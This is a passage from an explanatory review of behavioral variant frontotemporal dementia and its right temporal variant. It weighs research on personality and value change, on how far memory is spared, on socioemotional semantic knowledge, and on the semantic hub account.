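Patients with bvFTD and patients with semantic dementia did not differ significantly in repetitive behavior. Of 45 individual problems, 25 were more common in bvFTD, and none was more common in semantic dementia. The two diseases seem to disturb behavior in much the same ways, usually more severely in bvFTD.

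Rouse and colleagues found that apathy was worse in patients who did badly on tests of executive function, especially one in which they had to work out the rule governing a moving dot and notice when the rule changed. Apathy was also linked to shrinkage of the anterior cingulate cortex, but only after the researchers adjusted for total shrinkage and used a fairly lenient statistical threshold.

They also tested how well patients understood social concepts, such as emotions, norms and sarcasm, but these scores did not predict how badly patients behaved. This fits the idea that people with bvFTD can know the rules and still break them. The executive tests did not predict "challenging" behavior, such as impulsiveness and strange eating habits, either, so the results give little support to the simple view that patients misbehave because they can't control themselves. The participants had been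 ill for about six years on average, so the findings may not apply to early disease.

Behavior also seems to depend on which side of the brain the disease mainly affects. Gainotti (2019), in *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders*, reviews a study of 31 people with frontotemporal dementia. Socially undesirable behavior was an early symptom in 11 of the 12 whose disease was mainly on the right, but in only 2 of the 19 whose disease was mainly on the left. Some of the right-sided patients probably had mostly temporal damage, which has its own pattern of symptoms.

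### How traits change over time

Most studies of personality in bvFTD measure it once and ask relatives to recall what the patient was like before. In *Interpersonal traits change as a function of disease type and severity*, Sollberger, Neuhaus and colleagues (2011) instead collected ratings every year for one to four years. They followed 67 patients with bvFTD, 40 with semantic dementia and 81 with Alzheimer's disease, along with 65 healthy older people. Informants rated dominance, extraversion, warmth and ingenuousness (being straightforward and unassuming rather than arrogant or calculating).

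The patients' traits had already changed at the "very mild" stage, but this was also true in Alzheimer's disease, so personality change alone does not indicate bvFTD. A fall in the three traits that draw people together (extraversion, warmth and ingenuousness) and more rigid behavior toward others distinguished bvFTD and semantic dementia. The yearly ratings make this better evidence about the course of the disease than a single survey. However, the starting point still came from informants' memories, and some families took part for only one year, so the comparison of early and late stages is partly a comparison of different people.

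Conscientiousness may fall even further than warmth. Mahoney, Rohrer and colleagues (2011), in *Neuroanatomical profiles of personality change in frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, studied 30 patients, ten each with bvFTD, semantic dementia and the nonfluent language variant. A close relative rated each patient's "Big Five" traits at the time of the study and as they had been ten years earlier. The patients had been ill for between five and six years on average, so for most of them the earlier rating described their personality before the illness.

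In the bvFTD group, conscientiousness fell by 2.0 points on a five-point scale, like moving from "agree a little" to "disagree a little" on whether someone is a reliable worker. It fell by only about half a point in each of the other groups. People with bvFTD also became less open to new ideas (by 1.24 points) and less agreeable (by 0.74). They seemed less extraverted too, but with ten people the change was not statistically significant.

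A relative can see that someone no longer finishes jobs, but not why. Eight of the ten people with bvFTD scored in the bottom tenth on tests of executive function. Some of them may have cared about their work as much as ever but lost the ability to organize it. If so, part of the fall in "conscientiousness" would reflect a loss of skill.

On brain scans, patients who had become less agreeable tended to have lost more tissue on the underside of both frontal lobes, which fits the research on fixed lesions. But the strongest finding was that patients whose conscientiousness fell most had kept more tissue in part of the left temporal lobe. Mahoney and colleagues speculate that neglecting one's duties may require an intact grasp of one's selfish interests. I think most readers will prefer a more ordinary explanation, that a well-preserved left temporal lobe may have been a sign of having bvFTD.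 Two-thirds of the patients had language variants, which often damage the left temporal lobe, and they had lost less conscientiousness than the bvFTD group. However, the researchers report similar patterns within each group.

Ratings of patients' personalities before the illness can also be hard to interpret. In *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*, 27 people with frontotemporal dementia scored lower than the general population on extraversion and openness even for the years before their illness. They may always have been more reserved and conventional than other people, the disease may have begun earlier than anyone realized, or the patients' current behavior may have influenced how relatives remembered them. Toller and colleagues' bvFTD group was likewise rated as having been about ten points less warm than healthy people before the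 illness, although the difference fell just short of significance.

*Acquired Extroversion Associated With Bitemporal Variant of Frontotemporal Dementia* describes three patients who, unusually, became more outgoing. Their disease mainly affected both temporal lobes. The paper suggests that damage to the amygdala made other people seem less threatening, while relatively healthy anterior cingulate and dorsolateral regions preserved the patients' drive to approach strangers.

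### Changes of politics, religion, taste and dress

Some patients seem to acquire new convictions. Bruce Miller, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, noticed this in several of his patients and reviewed the records of 72 people with frontotemporal dementia. Miller and colleagues (2001), in *Neuroanatomy of the self*, found a dramatic change of self in seven of them. In six of the seven, the disease affected the right frontal lobe most.

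One patient, whom Miller describes in Scientific American's *Study Suggests Where Sense of Self Resides*, was a charming and dynamic real estate agent. She gave up designer clothes for cheap outfits and gaudy beads, asked strangers what their clothes had cost, and came to prefer fast food to the French food she had loved. Another, a lifelong conservative, became an animal rights activist. ABC News' *Brain Area Affects Sense of 'Self'* reported that the disease could also alter religious and social beliefs.

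Seven patients are too few to support Miller's claim, quoted in Newswise's *Minds Key to Self Image Discovered* (2001), that "one area of the brain controls much of our sense of self." Miller's team was also looking for striking changes. Some healthy people change their politics or religion in middle age, and it is hard to say how unusual the seven patients were without knowing how many do. The link with the right frontal lobe is harder to dismiss, because ordinary changes of mind should not cluster in patients with damage on one side of the brain.

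Whether these people had new values or had lost control of themselves is a separate question. Someone who has only lost control still holds their old values but fails to act on them, like a dieter who eats cake and regrets it. If the dieter's values had changed, they would no longer see a reason to refuse the cake.

Much of the real estate agent's behavior doesn't require a change in her values. Asking strangers about prices is ordinary disinhibition. Her new liking for fast food fits the appetite changes common in bvFTD and is weak evidence of what she thinks is important. Her clothes could reflect a new taste, or she may have stopped caring what other people thought of them.

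The activist is better evidence of changed values. Taking up a cause usually means acting repeatedly and for a reason, and poor impulse control alone would not explain the choice of cause. Even so, a compulsion can look like conviction. It would help to know whether the patient could defend the new views, gave anything up for them and still held them a year later. It would also help to know whether the patient had privately sympathized with the cause before the illness, since a loss of restraint might then have revealed an old value.

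Of the changes in these patients, coldness is the hardest to explain as a loss of control. Restraint holds back urges, so losing it should make people show more of what they feel. It does not explain why someone would feel less on seeing a needle prick a hand, or stay indifferent on hearing how their family has suffered. These patients' concern for others seems to have weakened, which is a change in their values even if no new value has replaced it. Weakened concern is also much better documented than conversion to a new cause. Toller and colleagues found a reliable loss of warmth in 15 of 21 patients, while Miller found a dramatic change of self in seven of 72.

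### A spreading disease and a fixed injury

bvFTD affects much more of the brain than the injuries of patients like EVR. Ilchovska, Lockwood and colleagues (2026), in *The neural bases of frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia subtypes*, combined 94 imaging experiments on bvFTD, covering 4,508 participants. The regions that were consistently abnormal included the medial frontal lobes, anterior cingulate cortex, insula, amygdala and hippocampus, as well as the caudate and thalamus, which lie deep in the brain and have connections with the frontal lobes.

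Viskontas, Possin and Miller, in *Symptoms of Frontotemporal Dementia Provide Insights into Orbitofrontal Cortex Function*, note that people with frontotemporal dementia, like patients with orbitofrontal injuries, have trouble when a choice stops bringing rewards. Both groups can become tactless, apathetic and emotionally blunted. But marked changes in eating and elaborate compulsions are more typical of bvFTD, perhaps because the disease also reaches the insula and deeper brain structures.

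The wider damage makes it harder to say which region causes which symptom. When the insula shrinks, the anterior cingulate cortex and the underside of the frontal lobes have usually begun to shrink too, so a symptom that correlates with shrinkage in one region may be caused by shrinkage in another. A small, stable lesion is better evidence that a particular region is necessary for a trait, while bvFTD is more useful for showing what happens, and in what order, when a whole network fails.

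After an injury, a patient can sometimes relearn routines, as Gage may have done on his coach route. In bvFTD the brain keeps deteriorating, so an arrangement that works this year may fail next year. Rouse and colleagues point out that growing apathy may also reduce other difficult behavior. For example, a man's conduct score may improve because he has stopped going outside, where he used to insult the neighbors. They also note that caregivers may overrate problems that are new and shocking, then underrate the same problems once they are used to them.

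## How far memory survives in frontotemporal dementia

Doctors have long described bvFTD as sparing memory, though the hippocampus often shrinks along with the frontal lobes. *Looking beneath the surface* notes that several of the patients in whom Arnold Pick first described the disease had prominent memory problems. Later researchers saw intact memory as a useful sign, and according to *Episodic memory in frontotemporal dementia*, the diagnostic criteria came to list amnesia as a reason to rule the disease out. This gave doctors a convenient way to tell bvFTD from Alzheimer's disease, which usually begins with failing memory for recent events.

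### What the averages mean for one patient

Memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is well below normal on average, but better than in Alzheimer's disease. *Meta-analytic Review of Memory Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Poos, Jiskoot and colleagues, 2018) combined 16 studies that had tested the memory of 383 people with bvFTD and 603 healthy people. On average, the people with bvFTD scored 1.10 standard deviations lower than the healthy people. It also combined 20 studies that compared 452 people with bvFTD and 874 with Alzheimer's disease, in which the bvFTD group scored 0.85 standard deviations higher on average.

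An effect size of −1.10 means that the average patient scores below about 86 percent of healthy people, and one patient in seven scores above the healthy average. An effect size of 0.85 means that, in a randomly chosen pair with one patient from each disease, the patient with bvFTD would score better about 73 percent of the time. Both interpretations assume that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width.

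Poos and colleagues also report how much the bell curves of memory scores for the two diseases overlap, measured as the area the curves share as a percentage of the total area they cover. The overlap ranged from 37 to 62 percent, depending on the kind of memory test. Recall tests separated the diseases best, with an effect size of 1.22, but even with those tests the best possible cutoff would misclassify roughly one patient in four.

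A 2026 review, *Memory, social cognition, and beyond*, still ranks delayed recall among the most reliable ways to tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. The two conclusions are compatible because a difference between group averages can be consistent across studies and still be a poor guide to one person's diagnosis.

### Failing to find a memory and failing to store it

People who argue that bvFTD spares memory usually say that patients still have their memories but search for them badly. They attribute this to damage to the prefrontal cortex, whereas a failure to store memories would suggest damage to the hippocampus.

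The Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test is meant to separate the two problems. The examiner shows 16 written words, four at a time, and asks for each by its category. For "dentist," the examiner would ask which word was a profession. This checks that the person has taken in the words. The person then recalls as many as possible without help (free recall), and the examiner names the category of each missing word as a prompt (cued recall). They do this three times, then once more after about half an hour. Some versions add a recognition test, in which the person picks out the original words from a longer list.

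Here are invented scores out of 16 for three people after the delay:

| | Free recall | Free plus cued recall | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who is healthy | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Ben, who searches badly | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Carla, who stores badly | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Ben and Carla would look equally forgetful on a test of free recall alone. When given the categories, Ben recalls ten of the 11 words he had missed, so he must have stored those ten. Carla recalls only three of hers, and she doesn't recognize many of the others when she sees them.

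Patients' scores on memory tests can be hard to interpret. A category cue can help a patient guess, and it can help them recall a weakly stored word as well as one that is stored well but hard to retrieve. An impulsive patient may say yes to every word on the recognition list, so the examiner also has to count how many of the accepted words were not on the original list.

Macchitella, Tosi and colleagues (2023), in *Genuine Memory Deficits as Assessed by the Free and Cued Selective Reminding*, combined 16 studies that used this test. After the delay, people with bvFTD were 2.19 standard deviations below healthy people in free recall and 1.25 below them once cues were added. Cues narrowed the gap without closing it, which suggests that patients have trouble with both searching and storage. (Each figure is in standard deviations of its own score, so we cannot subtract one from the other to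 work out how much of the problem is due to searching.)

People with bvFTD scored higher than people with Alzheimer's disease by 1.14 standard deviations on memory tests without cues and by 1.00 with them. If the main difference between the diseases were poor searching in bvFTD, cues should have helped people with bvFTD more and widened the gap. Poos and colleagues likewise found a smaller gap on recognition than on recall, though only five of their studies had tested recognition.

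*Can cognitive assessment really discriminate early stages of Alzheimer's and behavioural variant* (Reul, Lohmann and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in patients at an early stage. Those with bvFTD scored 1.74 standard deviations below the norm when recalling words but only 0.77 below when recognizing them. Those with Alzheimer's disease scored 2.98 below in recall and 4.14 below in recognition. *False Recognition in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer's Disease* describes the same inconsistency across earlier studies. Some found normal recognition in bvFTD, while others found it as poor as in Alzheimer's disease.

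Patients may differ so much that the average describes few of them. In the studies that Macchitella and colleagues combined, scores with cues varied about three times as much among people with bvFTD as among healthy people. In *Social cognition deficits*, Bertoux, de Souza and colleagues classed 19 of 38 people with bvFTD as amnesic because their scores with cues fell in the lowest tenth for their age and education. These 19 did about as badly as people with Alzheimer's disease, while the other 19 did much better. Johnen and Bertoux estimate that about half of patients resemble Ben in the example, and that storage problems are about as common.

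Jaeger, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested memory for places instead of words in *Spatial memory retrieval under cueing in behavioral frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer’s disease*. They showed people 56 objects, each on the left or right of a screen, then asked which side each had been on. The 20 people with bvFTD did worse than healthy people and not significantly better than the 18 people with Alzheimer's disease. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the diseases. On a separate picture-memory test, which only some participants took, those with bvFTD did better than those with Alzheimer's disease.

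For some objects, Jaeger and colleagues also showed an arrow that pointed to the correct side two-thirds of the time. People with bvFTD, like healthy people, did better when the arrow was right than when it was wrong, but those with Alzheimer's disease showed no reliable difference. Following the arrow without remembering the object would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the arrows helped people with bvFTD to find stored memories.

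### Damage to the hippocampus

Brain scans also suggest that poor searching is only part of the problem. Bertoux, Flanagan and colleagues, in *Structural anatomical investigation of long-term memory deficit in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, studied 35 people with bvFTD in Paris and Santiago, along with 34 with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people. Two raters who did not know the diagnoses scored the shrinkage of each brain region from 0 to 4. The hippocampus had shrunk in both diseases, but slightly more in Alzheimer's.

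In the bvFTD group, shrinkage in and around the hippocampus and at the front of the prefrontal cortex best predicted both free recall and the total score with cues. Forty-three percent of the group were amnesic, compared with 85 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. The 43 percent figure is not fully independent of the 50 percent in the social cognition study, because both studies drew patients from the same Paris hospital. But the rate among the 12 Chilean patients was almost the same, at 42 percent. *Episodic Memory in Amnestic Behavioral Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer’s Disease* also reports that 42 percent of 38 people with bvFTD had poor delayed recall like that in Alzheimer's disease, and that these patients had lost more tissue from the inner part of the left temporal lobe.

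Older patients may be especially prone to this damage. *Brief reviews* summarizes an autopsy study by Baborie and colleagues of 11 people who developed frontotemporal degeneration in old age. Memory loss was among the first symptoms in seven of them. Nine of the 11 had hippocampal sclerosis, a severe loss of the main nerve cells in the hippocampus, compared with seven of 19 people who had become ill younger. Genes may also matter. Poos and colleagues cite a study that found memory disorders in 89 percent of people with a mutation in GRN, a gene highly active in the hippocampus.

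However, shrinkage of the hippocampus alone doesn't determine how much a person forgets. *Hemispheric asymmetries in hippocampal volume related to memory in left and right* reports that similar shrinkage generally harms memory less in the temporal variants of frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, possibly because the back of the hippocampus or other memory regions are less damaged. The frontal lobes also contribute to memory. Wong, Flanagan and colleagues (2014), in *Contrasting Prefrontal Cortex Contributions to Episodic Memory Dysfunction in Behavioural Variant Frontotemporal*, found that recall in bvFTD was worse in patients with more shrinkage of the vmPFC and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, though these regions tend to shrink along with the hippocampus.

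### Wrong diagnoses

All of these results depend on correct diagnoses. Autopsies in the study by Piguet and colleagues showed that some people diagnosed with bvFTD had Alzheimer's disease instead, and including such patients could make memory in bvFTD look worse than it is. But doctors who expect bvFTD to spare memory may also misdiagnose amnesic bvFTD patients with Alzheimer's disease, which would exclude them from studies of bvFTD. Poos and colleagues suspect that their own results underestimate the memory problem for this reason.

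Studies can also include people with a "phenocopy" of bvFTD, who behave as if they had the disease but do not deteriorate over the years. In *Neural correlates of episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Pennington, Hodges and Hornberger (2011) think these people explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies, because most of them do about as well as healthy people on memory tests. Someone looking for a case of dramatic character change with perfect memory might therefore pick a person who has no degenerative disease.

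Biological evidence helps exclude such cases. Reul and colleagues started with 317 people at a German memory clinic and selected 26 with bvFTD and 43 with Alzheimer's disease. All were at an early stage, and their brain scans, later course of illness and, in nearly all cases, spinal fluid fitted the diagnosis. Depending on the memory test, 31 to 50 percent of those with bvFTD were impaired, compared with 53 to 95 percent of those with Alzheimer's.

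Autopsies provide stronger evidence. Bertoux, Cassagnaud and colleagues (2020), in *Does amnesia specifically predict Alzheimer's pathology?*, followed 91 people with dementia from their first visits to French memory clinics until death. Autopsy showed frontotemporal degeneration in 36 of them, and 16 of those (44 percent) had been amnesic at their first visit. Of the 41 with Alzheimer's pathology, alone or mixed with another disease, 13 had not been amnesic. Eight of the 11 people with the most severe amnesia did not meet the study's criteria for Alzheimer's pathology. Some of the 36 may have had a language variant of frontotemporal dementia, which could make a word-based memory test harder, but misdiagnosed Alzheimer's disease cannot explain the group's poor scores.

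Other figures are much lower. *Looking beneath the surface* cites a study in which only 10 percent of autopsy-confirmed patients had amnesia at their first evaluation. In a 2026 report from northern Thailand, *Clinical characteristics and neuropsychiatric profiles of young-onset dementia*, 10 of 11 people with bvFTD had the traditional profile of poor executive function and relatively spared memory. By contrast, 69 of Piguet and colleagues' 110 patients had memory problems, including 11 who were unimpaired in the other two abilities tested.

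Length of illness may explain part of this gap. The Thai patients were typically diagnosed 13 months after their first symptoms, while Reul and colleagues' patients had been ill for a little over two years and the Sydney patients for more than four. Memory trouble was more common in the groups that had been ill for longer. But the three studies used different tests, and in the social cognition study, the amnesic and non-amnesic patients had been ill for about the same length of time. Some patients probably develop amnesia early, while others keep a fairly good memory for years.

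### Whether character and memory decline together

If bvFTD changed character by damaging memory, the patients with the worst memory should have changed the most. The social cognition study is the best test of this so far. Bertoux and colleagues asked the 19 amnesic and 19 non-amnesic patients to name the emotions in photographs of faces and to spot and explain tactless remarks in short stories. Both groups did very badly, and the amnesic patients were hardly worse. Their combined score was 3.25 standard deviations below that of healthy people, compared with 3.22 for the non-amnesic patients. The two groups also had similar scores on executive tests.

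Wong and colleagues compared recall with performance on tasks that depend on the vmPFC, including the Iowa Gambling Task and a test of recognizing emotions in filmed scenes. Across all participants, people who recalled more tended to do better on these tasks (a correlation of 0.56), which is unsurprising in a sample that mixes healthy people with patients. Among the 22 participants with bvFTD, the correlation was not statistically significant.

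Neither study measured character directly, and someone can read faces well and still be unkind. All the patients had bvFTD, so the researchers could compare only people whose conduct had already changed. A better study would compare relatives' yearly ratings of warmth or conscientiousness with yearly memory scores in the same patients. Both would probably fall as the disease spread, so the researchers would need to check whether patients whose memory declined faster than average also had faster declines in these ratings.

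Individual cases show that character can change before memory fails. *The clinical, neuroanatomical, and neuropathologic phenotype of TBK1-associated frontotemporal dementia* describes a 64-year-old man who had become rigid, obsessive, apathetic and less empathetic over 18 months. He scored 30 out of 30 on a short dementia test, and detailed testing found nothing wrong with his thinking or memory. Two years later he had trouble naming things and remembering faces, and his verbal memory for events began to fail only after that. His disease started in the right temporal lobe, so he may not be typical of bvFTD, but his loss of empathy cannot have resulted from a memory problem that tests detected only years later.

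### What "intact memory" should mean

Saying that bvFTD leaves memory intact is misleading. Memory is relatively spared compared with that of the average person with Alzheimer's disease, but this is untrue of many individual patients. When someone with bvFTD is described as "amnesic", it usually means that they scored low on a word-list test, not that they have lost their past as Henry Molaison did. Such a score reveals little about whether they remember events like their wedding.

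Other abilities often survive better than recall. Only 8 percent of Reul and colleagues' patients with bvFTD had trouble naming objects, a rough check of semantic memory. *How preserved is episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia?* (2010) found that patients whose memory was about as poor as in Alzheimer's disease still knew the date and where they were. Relatives in Wong and colleagues' study reported about as many everyday problems with memory and orientation in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because they notice forgetting more than intact orientation. Some of what looks like forgetting may also be inattention or indifference.

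Character changes early in bvFTD, when memory for events may be normal, mildly impaired or as poor as in Alzheimer's disease. A claim that a particular patient's memory was intact should include the test used, how long the patient had been ill and the evidence for the diagnosis. For the man of 64, the claim meets this standard at his first visit, but not by the time he died eight years later.

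## The right temporal variant and the loss of socioemotional knowledge

The right temporal variant mainly damages semantic memory, whereas most memory tests for bvFTD check whether patients can recall something they have just learned. As cells die in the right anterior temporal lobe, patients lose their knowledge of people, emotional expressions and social concepts, and their families often describe them as cold. Some of the apparent change in character may come from not knowing who someone is or what their tears mean.

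### What patients no longer recognize

One woman with this variant knew her grandson at once in his mechanic's overalls but not in ordinary clothes. She recognized the local priest only when he wore his black cassock in church. She was using her general knowledge of mechanics and priests to make up for her lost knowledge of these two people. Even when she recognized someone, she could not describe her feelings about them. Ulugut, Younes and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, discuss her case and point out that patients also fail to recognize familiar voices. The common name "face blindness" is therefore too narrow.

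When another patient's wife was crying after the shooting at Virginia Tech, he could not understand why she was sad, and asked for a ham sandwich. His case comes from *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right anterior temporal predominance* (Ulugut, Bertoux and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of the variant so far, which gathered the records of 360 patients from 18 centers in 12 countries. At the first visit, 65 percent had lost empathy, 60 percent had trouble recognizing faces and 74 percent behaved inappropriately. Some of the inappropriate behavior had an innocent explanation. For example, one woman stared at strangers to work out whether she knew them.

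Some of the patients had also taken tests of social understanding:

| Task | Patients tested | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing sarcasm in filmed conversations | 24 | 100% |
| Understanding sincere remarks in the same films | 24 | 36% |
| Working out what someone feels | 9 | 100% |
| Working out what someone thinks or believes | 15 | 33% |
| Matching faces that show the same emotion | 35 | 88% |
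| Telling famous faces from unfamiliar ones | 24 | 91% |
| Matching photographs of the same face | 31 | 48% |

Most of these patients understood what people meant when they said it plainly, but missed what tone of voice or expression added. The last row complicates the claim that they see faces normally and have lost only the meaning, because about half did badly at matching faces, which requires no knowledge of the person. The study also tested few patients and had no comparison group with another form of dementia.

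Understanding of abstract social concepts can decline too. In a brain-imaging study described by Ulugut and colleagues (2025), people with frontotemporal degeneration who had low activity in the upper part of the right anterior temporal lobe had more trouble with social words, such as "polite" and "stingy," than with words about animals, such as "trainable" and "nutritious."

Suppose a grandmother has all three problems. When her grandson visits, she doesn't recognize him, can't see that he is close to tears and is no longer sure what "grateful" means. She probably won't treat him warmly, though she might if she understood the situation.

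Some patients become more effusive instead. Thompson, Kobylecki and colleagues (2026), in *Frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, found an exuberant, over-demonstrative manner in 32 percent of 25 patients with mainly right-sided shrinkage and 8 percent of 26 with mainly left-sided shrinkage. The exuberant patients enthused about the clinic's staff and even the test materials, rather like young children seeing something for the first time. The researchers think ordinary things may have seemed new because the patients no longer knew what they were.

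### The semantic hub

The hub account of semantic memory explains why such different losses might occur together. On this account, regions called "spokes" across the cortex each handle one aspect of a thing, such as its appearance, sound or name. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes combines these aspects into a single concept. Hearing a grandson's voice can then bring to mind his face, his name and the fact that he repairs cars. The hub also draws on many past experiences at once, so a person can recognize sadness in a face they have never seen.

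When the hub degenerates, patients lose some concepts and confuse others. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* gives the example of a grandparent comforting a crying child. The grandparent has to recognize the child, understand the sobs and tears, and know how grandparents usually respond. Someone who has lost the meaning of tears may do nothing, and someone who can't tell one child from another may hug a stranger's child. Both grandparents might be as kind as ever, even though the first would look cold and the second disinhibited.

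Researchers disagree mainly about whether the right side of the hub has a specialized function. In 2022 Kyan Younes and colleagues proposed that it holds socioemotional knowledge, while the left side deals mainly with words and objects. Others suspect the right side handles all kinds of non-verbal information. One man with right temporal degeneration could identify only six of 20 famous monuments from photographs, but 17 when he heard their names. He still found his way around his hometown by reading street and restaurant signs. Monuments are not especially social, so his case fits the broader, non-verbal account better.

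His case also shows that knowledge that seems lost is sometimes still there. He knew a good deal about the monuments but could not recall it when shown a picture. Several studies have found that some patients can likewise describe a person when given a name but not when shown a face.

### Evidence that the right side is special

Younes and colleagues found that the most common first symptoms in their patients were loss of empathy (27 percent), loss of knowledge about particular people (23 percent) and compulsive or rigid behavior (18 percent). Patients with mainly right temporal damage were worse at detecting sarcasm than those with mainly left temporal or frontal damage. They also had trouble working out what other people felt, whereas patients with mainly frontal damage had more trouble working out what others thought. This contrast suggests that coldness in the right temporal variant may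 have a different cause from coldness in other patients with bvFTD.

A smaller study, *A tale of two hemispheres*, compared ten people whose semantic dementia was mainly on the right with 12 whose disease was mainly on the left. The right-sided group was worse at recognizing happiness and anger in faces, and caregivers rated it lower in empathic concern. The difficulty with anger remained after the researchers adjusted for face processing and semantic knowledge, so a general loss of concepts does not fully explain it. But the two groups did about equally well with videos that included voices and context. The right-sided patients' extra difficulty may therefore lie partly in reading expressions without the other clues that people usually have in everyday life.

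In *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy*, Ulugut, Mandelli and colleagues (2025) scanned 22 patients and 48 healthy people lying still with their eyes closed, and measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. The patients had a weaker connection between the right temporal lobe and the angular gyrus, a region farther back that helps combine information from the senses. The weaker the connection, the worse patients did on tests of famous faces and facial emotions (a correlation of 0.47).

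This finding is weaker evidence for a right-sided specialty than it appears. The same test scores correlated at 0.40 with the matching connection on the left. That correlation was not statistically significant, but 22 patients are too few to show that it really differs from the 0.47 on the right.

The network study is more interesting on rigidity and intense preoccupations, which lost knowledge doesn't easily explain. In the 2024 cohort, 78 percent of patients were rigid or preoccupied with particular interests, most often schedules, food, and puzzles or computer games. One woman dressed entirely in blue every Monday and ate only pasta. No longer understanding most foods might explain why someone sticks to pasta, but not why some patients pursue a single activity for hours every day.

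Ulugut and colleagues found that a connection between the right frontal and parietal lobes, in a network that helps people keep their attention on a task, was stronger in patients than in healthy people. It tended to be stronger in patients with more marked fixed interests (a correlation of 0.63). The strength of the damaged temporal connection was unrelated to these interests. The researchers suggest that patients turn away from social activities they no longer understand, while an overactive attention network keeps them absorbed in solitary ones. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the team scored the fixed interests from old case notes on a scale of 0 to 4 and did not correct for the risk of chance differences when comparing connection strength across many places in the brain.

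### Evidence for one hub on both sides

*Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* (Rouse, Halai and colleagues, 2024) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that social knowledge is stored on the right side of the brain. Earlier studies had usually tested one kind of social concept without checking whether patients did just as badly on comparable non-social ones. Rouse and colleagues tested knowledge of famous people, emotions, social norms, sarcasm and abstract social words, and matched several of the tests with non-social versions. The participants were 26 people with bvFTD, 22 with semantic dementia, 18 who had had one anterior temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy, and 19 healthy people.

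On a test of choosing words with similar meanings, these were the average scores out of 36:

| Group | Social words | Non-social words |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 33.9 | 35.6 |
| bvFTD | 26.4 | 28.1 |
| Semantic dementia | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Left temporal lobe removed | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| Right temporal lobe removed | 32.3 | 34.9 |

People with semantic dementia scored about nine points below healthy people on social words and ten points below on non-social words. Across all 48 people with dementia, overall scores for social and non-social knowledge correlated at 0.85. Some of that correlation probably reflects disease stage, because people who have been ill for longer tend to do worse on everything. But no patient had a selective loss of social words, and semantic scores depended on the total tissue lost from the two anterior temporal lobes. Whether the loss was mainly on the left or the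 right made no significant difference.

The operations are especially informative because a surgeon removes tissue from one side only, whereas the dementia nearly always affects both. If the right side were the main store of social knowledge, removing it should cause a marked social deficit. The seven people who had lost the right side had only mild problems with meaning, and did no worse on social knowledge than the 11 who had lost the left. Many of the 18 surgical patients had lost about as much tissue as some of the people with semantic dementia, so the amount of damage can't explain why the surgical patients did so much better.

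Rouse and colleagues think that each side can largely compensate for the loss of the other. In a computer model of a hub with two connected halves, damage to one half left the other working accurately but more slowly. The same amount of damage spread over both halves did much more harm. Long-standing epilepsy might instead have caused semantic memory to move out of the diseased lobe before surgery, although this is less likely because the patients' seizures had begun in adulthood.

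A more serious weakness is that the study included very few people with the right temporal variant. A later paper by the same team, apparently on almost the same patients, reports 18 people with semantic dementia mainly on the left and only three with it mainly on the right. A sample with three such people could easily miss a loss typical of the right temporal variant.

Studies of right-sided disease have the opposite problem, because their patients rarely have damage on the right alone. In the cohort of 360, only four had no visible shrinkage in the left temporal lobe or either frontal lobe. Three behaved inappropriately and had become rigid, and two had lost empathy. These cases suggest that early right-sided disease can change behavior, but four people are too few to show how often it does, and a scan can look normal where cells are already failing.

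Thompson and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using scans to select both groups, rather than comparing patients with right-sided shrinkage to patients with a language diagnosis. Personality or behavior was one of the main complaints for 84 percent of the right-sided patients and 42 percent of the left-sided ones. But the gap was often much smaller when clinicians asked about specific symptoms. For example, they recorded reduced empathy in 58 percent of the right-sided group and 48 percent of the left-sided group. Trouble recognizing people was at first more common in the right-sided group (68 versus 39 percent), but by follow-up the figures were 76 and 65 percent.

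Families may notice different things. If a woman can no longer find words, her relatives are likely to tell the doctor about that before mentioning that she has become less considerate. People with right-sided disease also tend to reach a clinic later, after both temporal lobes and the frontal lobes have shrunk further. The right side may still matter more for faces, voices and expressions, but the evidence favors a difference of degree between the two sides over a separate store of social knowledge.

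### Lost knowledge and lost control

*A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* proposes that people need both social knowledge and control over how they use it to behave appropriately. Social knowledge depends on the left and right anterior temporal lobes. Control depends on the prefrontal cortex, especially its underside and inner surface, and includes weighing up what an action is worth, adapting to the situation and holding back impulses.

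A man who has lost social knowledge may hug a stranger's crying child because he takes the child for his grandson. A man who has lost control may hug the child despite knowing that the child is a stranger's and that the parents will be alarmed. According to the model, the first problem is more typical of semantic dementia and the second of bvFTD. EVR, who could reason well about social situations but managed his own life badly, would have the second problem. In one experiment the paper describes, people with bvFTD were less able than others to adjust their distance depending on whether someone was a stranger or a relative.

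If the model is right, patients who have lost more social knowledge should behave worse, at least in semantic dementia. But in the 2025 study by Rouse and colleagues, which comes from the same team as the model, neither social knowledge nor shrinkage of the anterior temporal lobes predicted conduct. *A tale of two hemispheres* did find that people with semantic dementia who had more severe social and emotional problems also showed more behavioral change, but it included only 22 patients.

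The questionnaires may be part of the problem. They mostly measure how often a patient does something odd, so a hug given in error counts the same as a hug given on impulse. Watching what patients do after someone explains the situation would provide better evidence. An explanation should help the man who mistook the child for his grandson much more than the man who already knew the child was not his grandson.

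### The dispute over names and criteria

Doctors have called this condition right temporal variant FTD, right-sided semantic dementia, and right temporal primary progressive aphasia, although language is often not the first ability to decline. Younes and colleagues proposed "semantic behavioral-variant FTD" to cover both the lost knowledge and the changed behavior.

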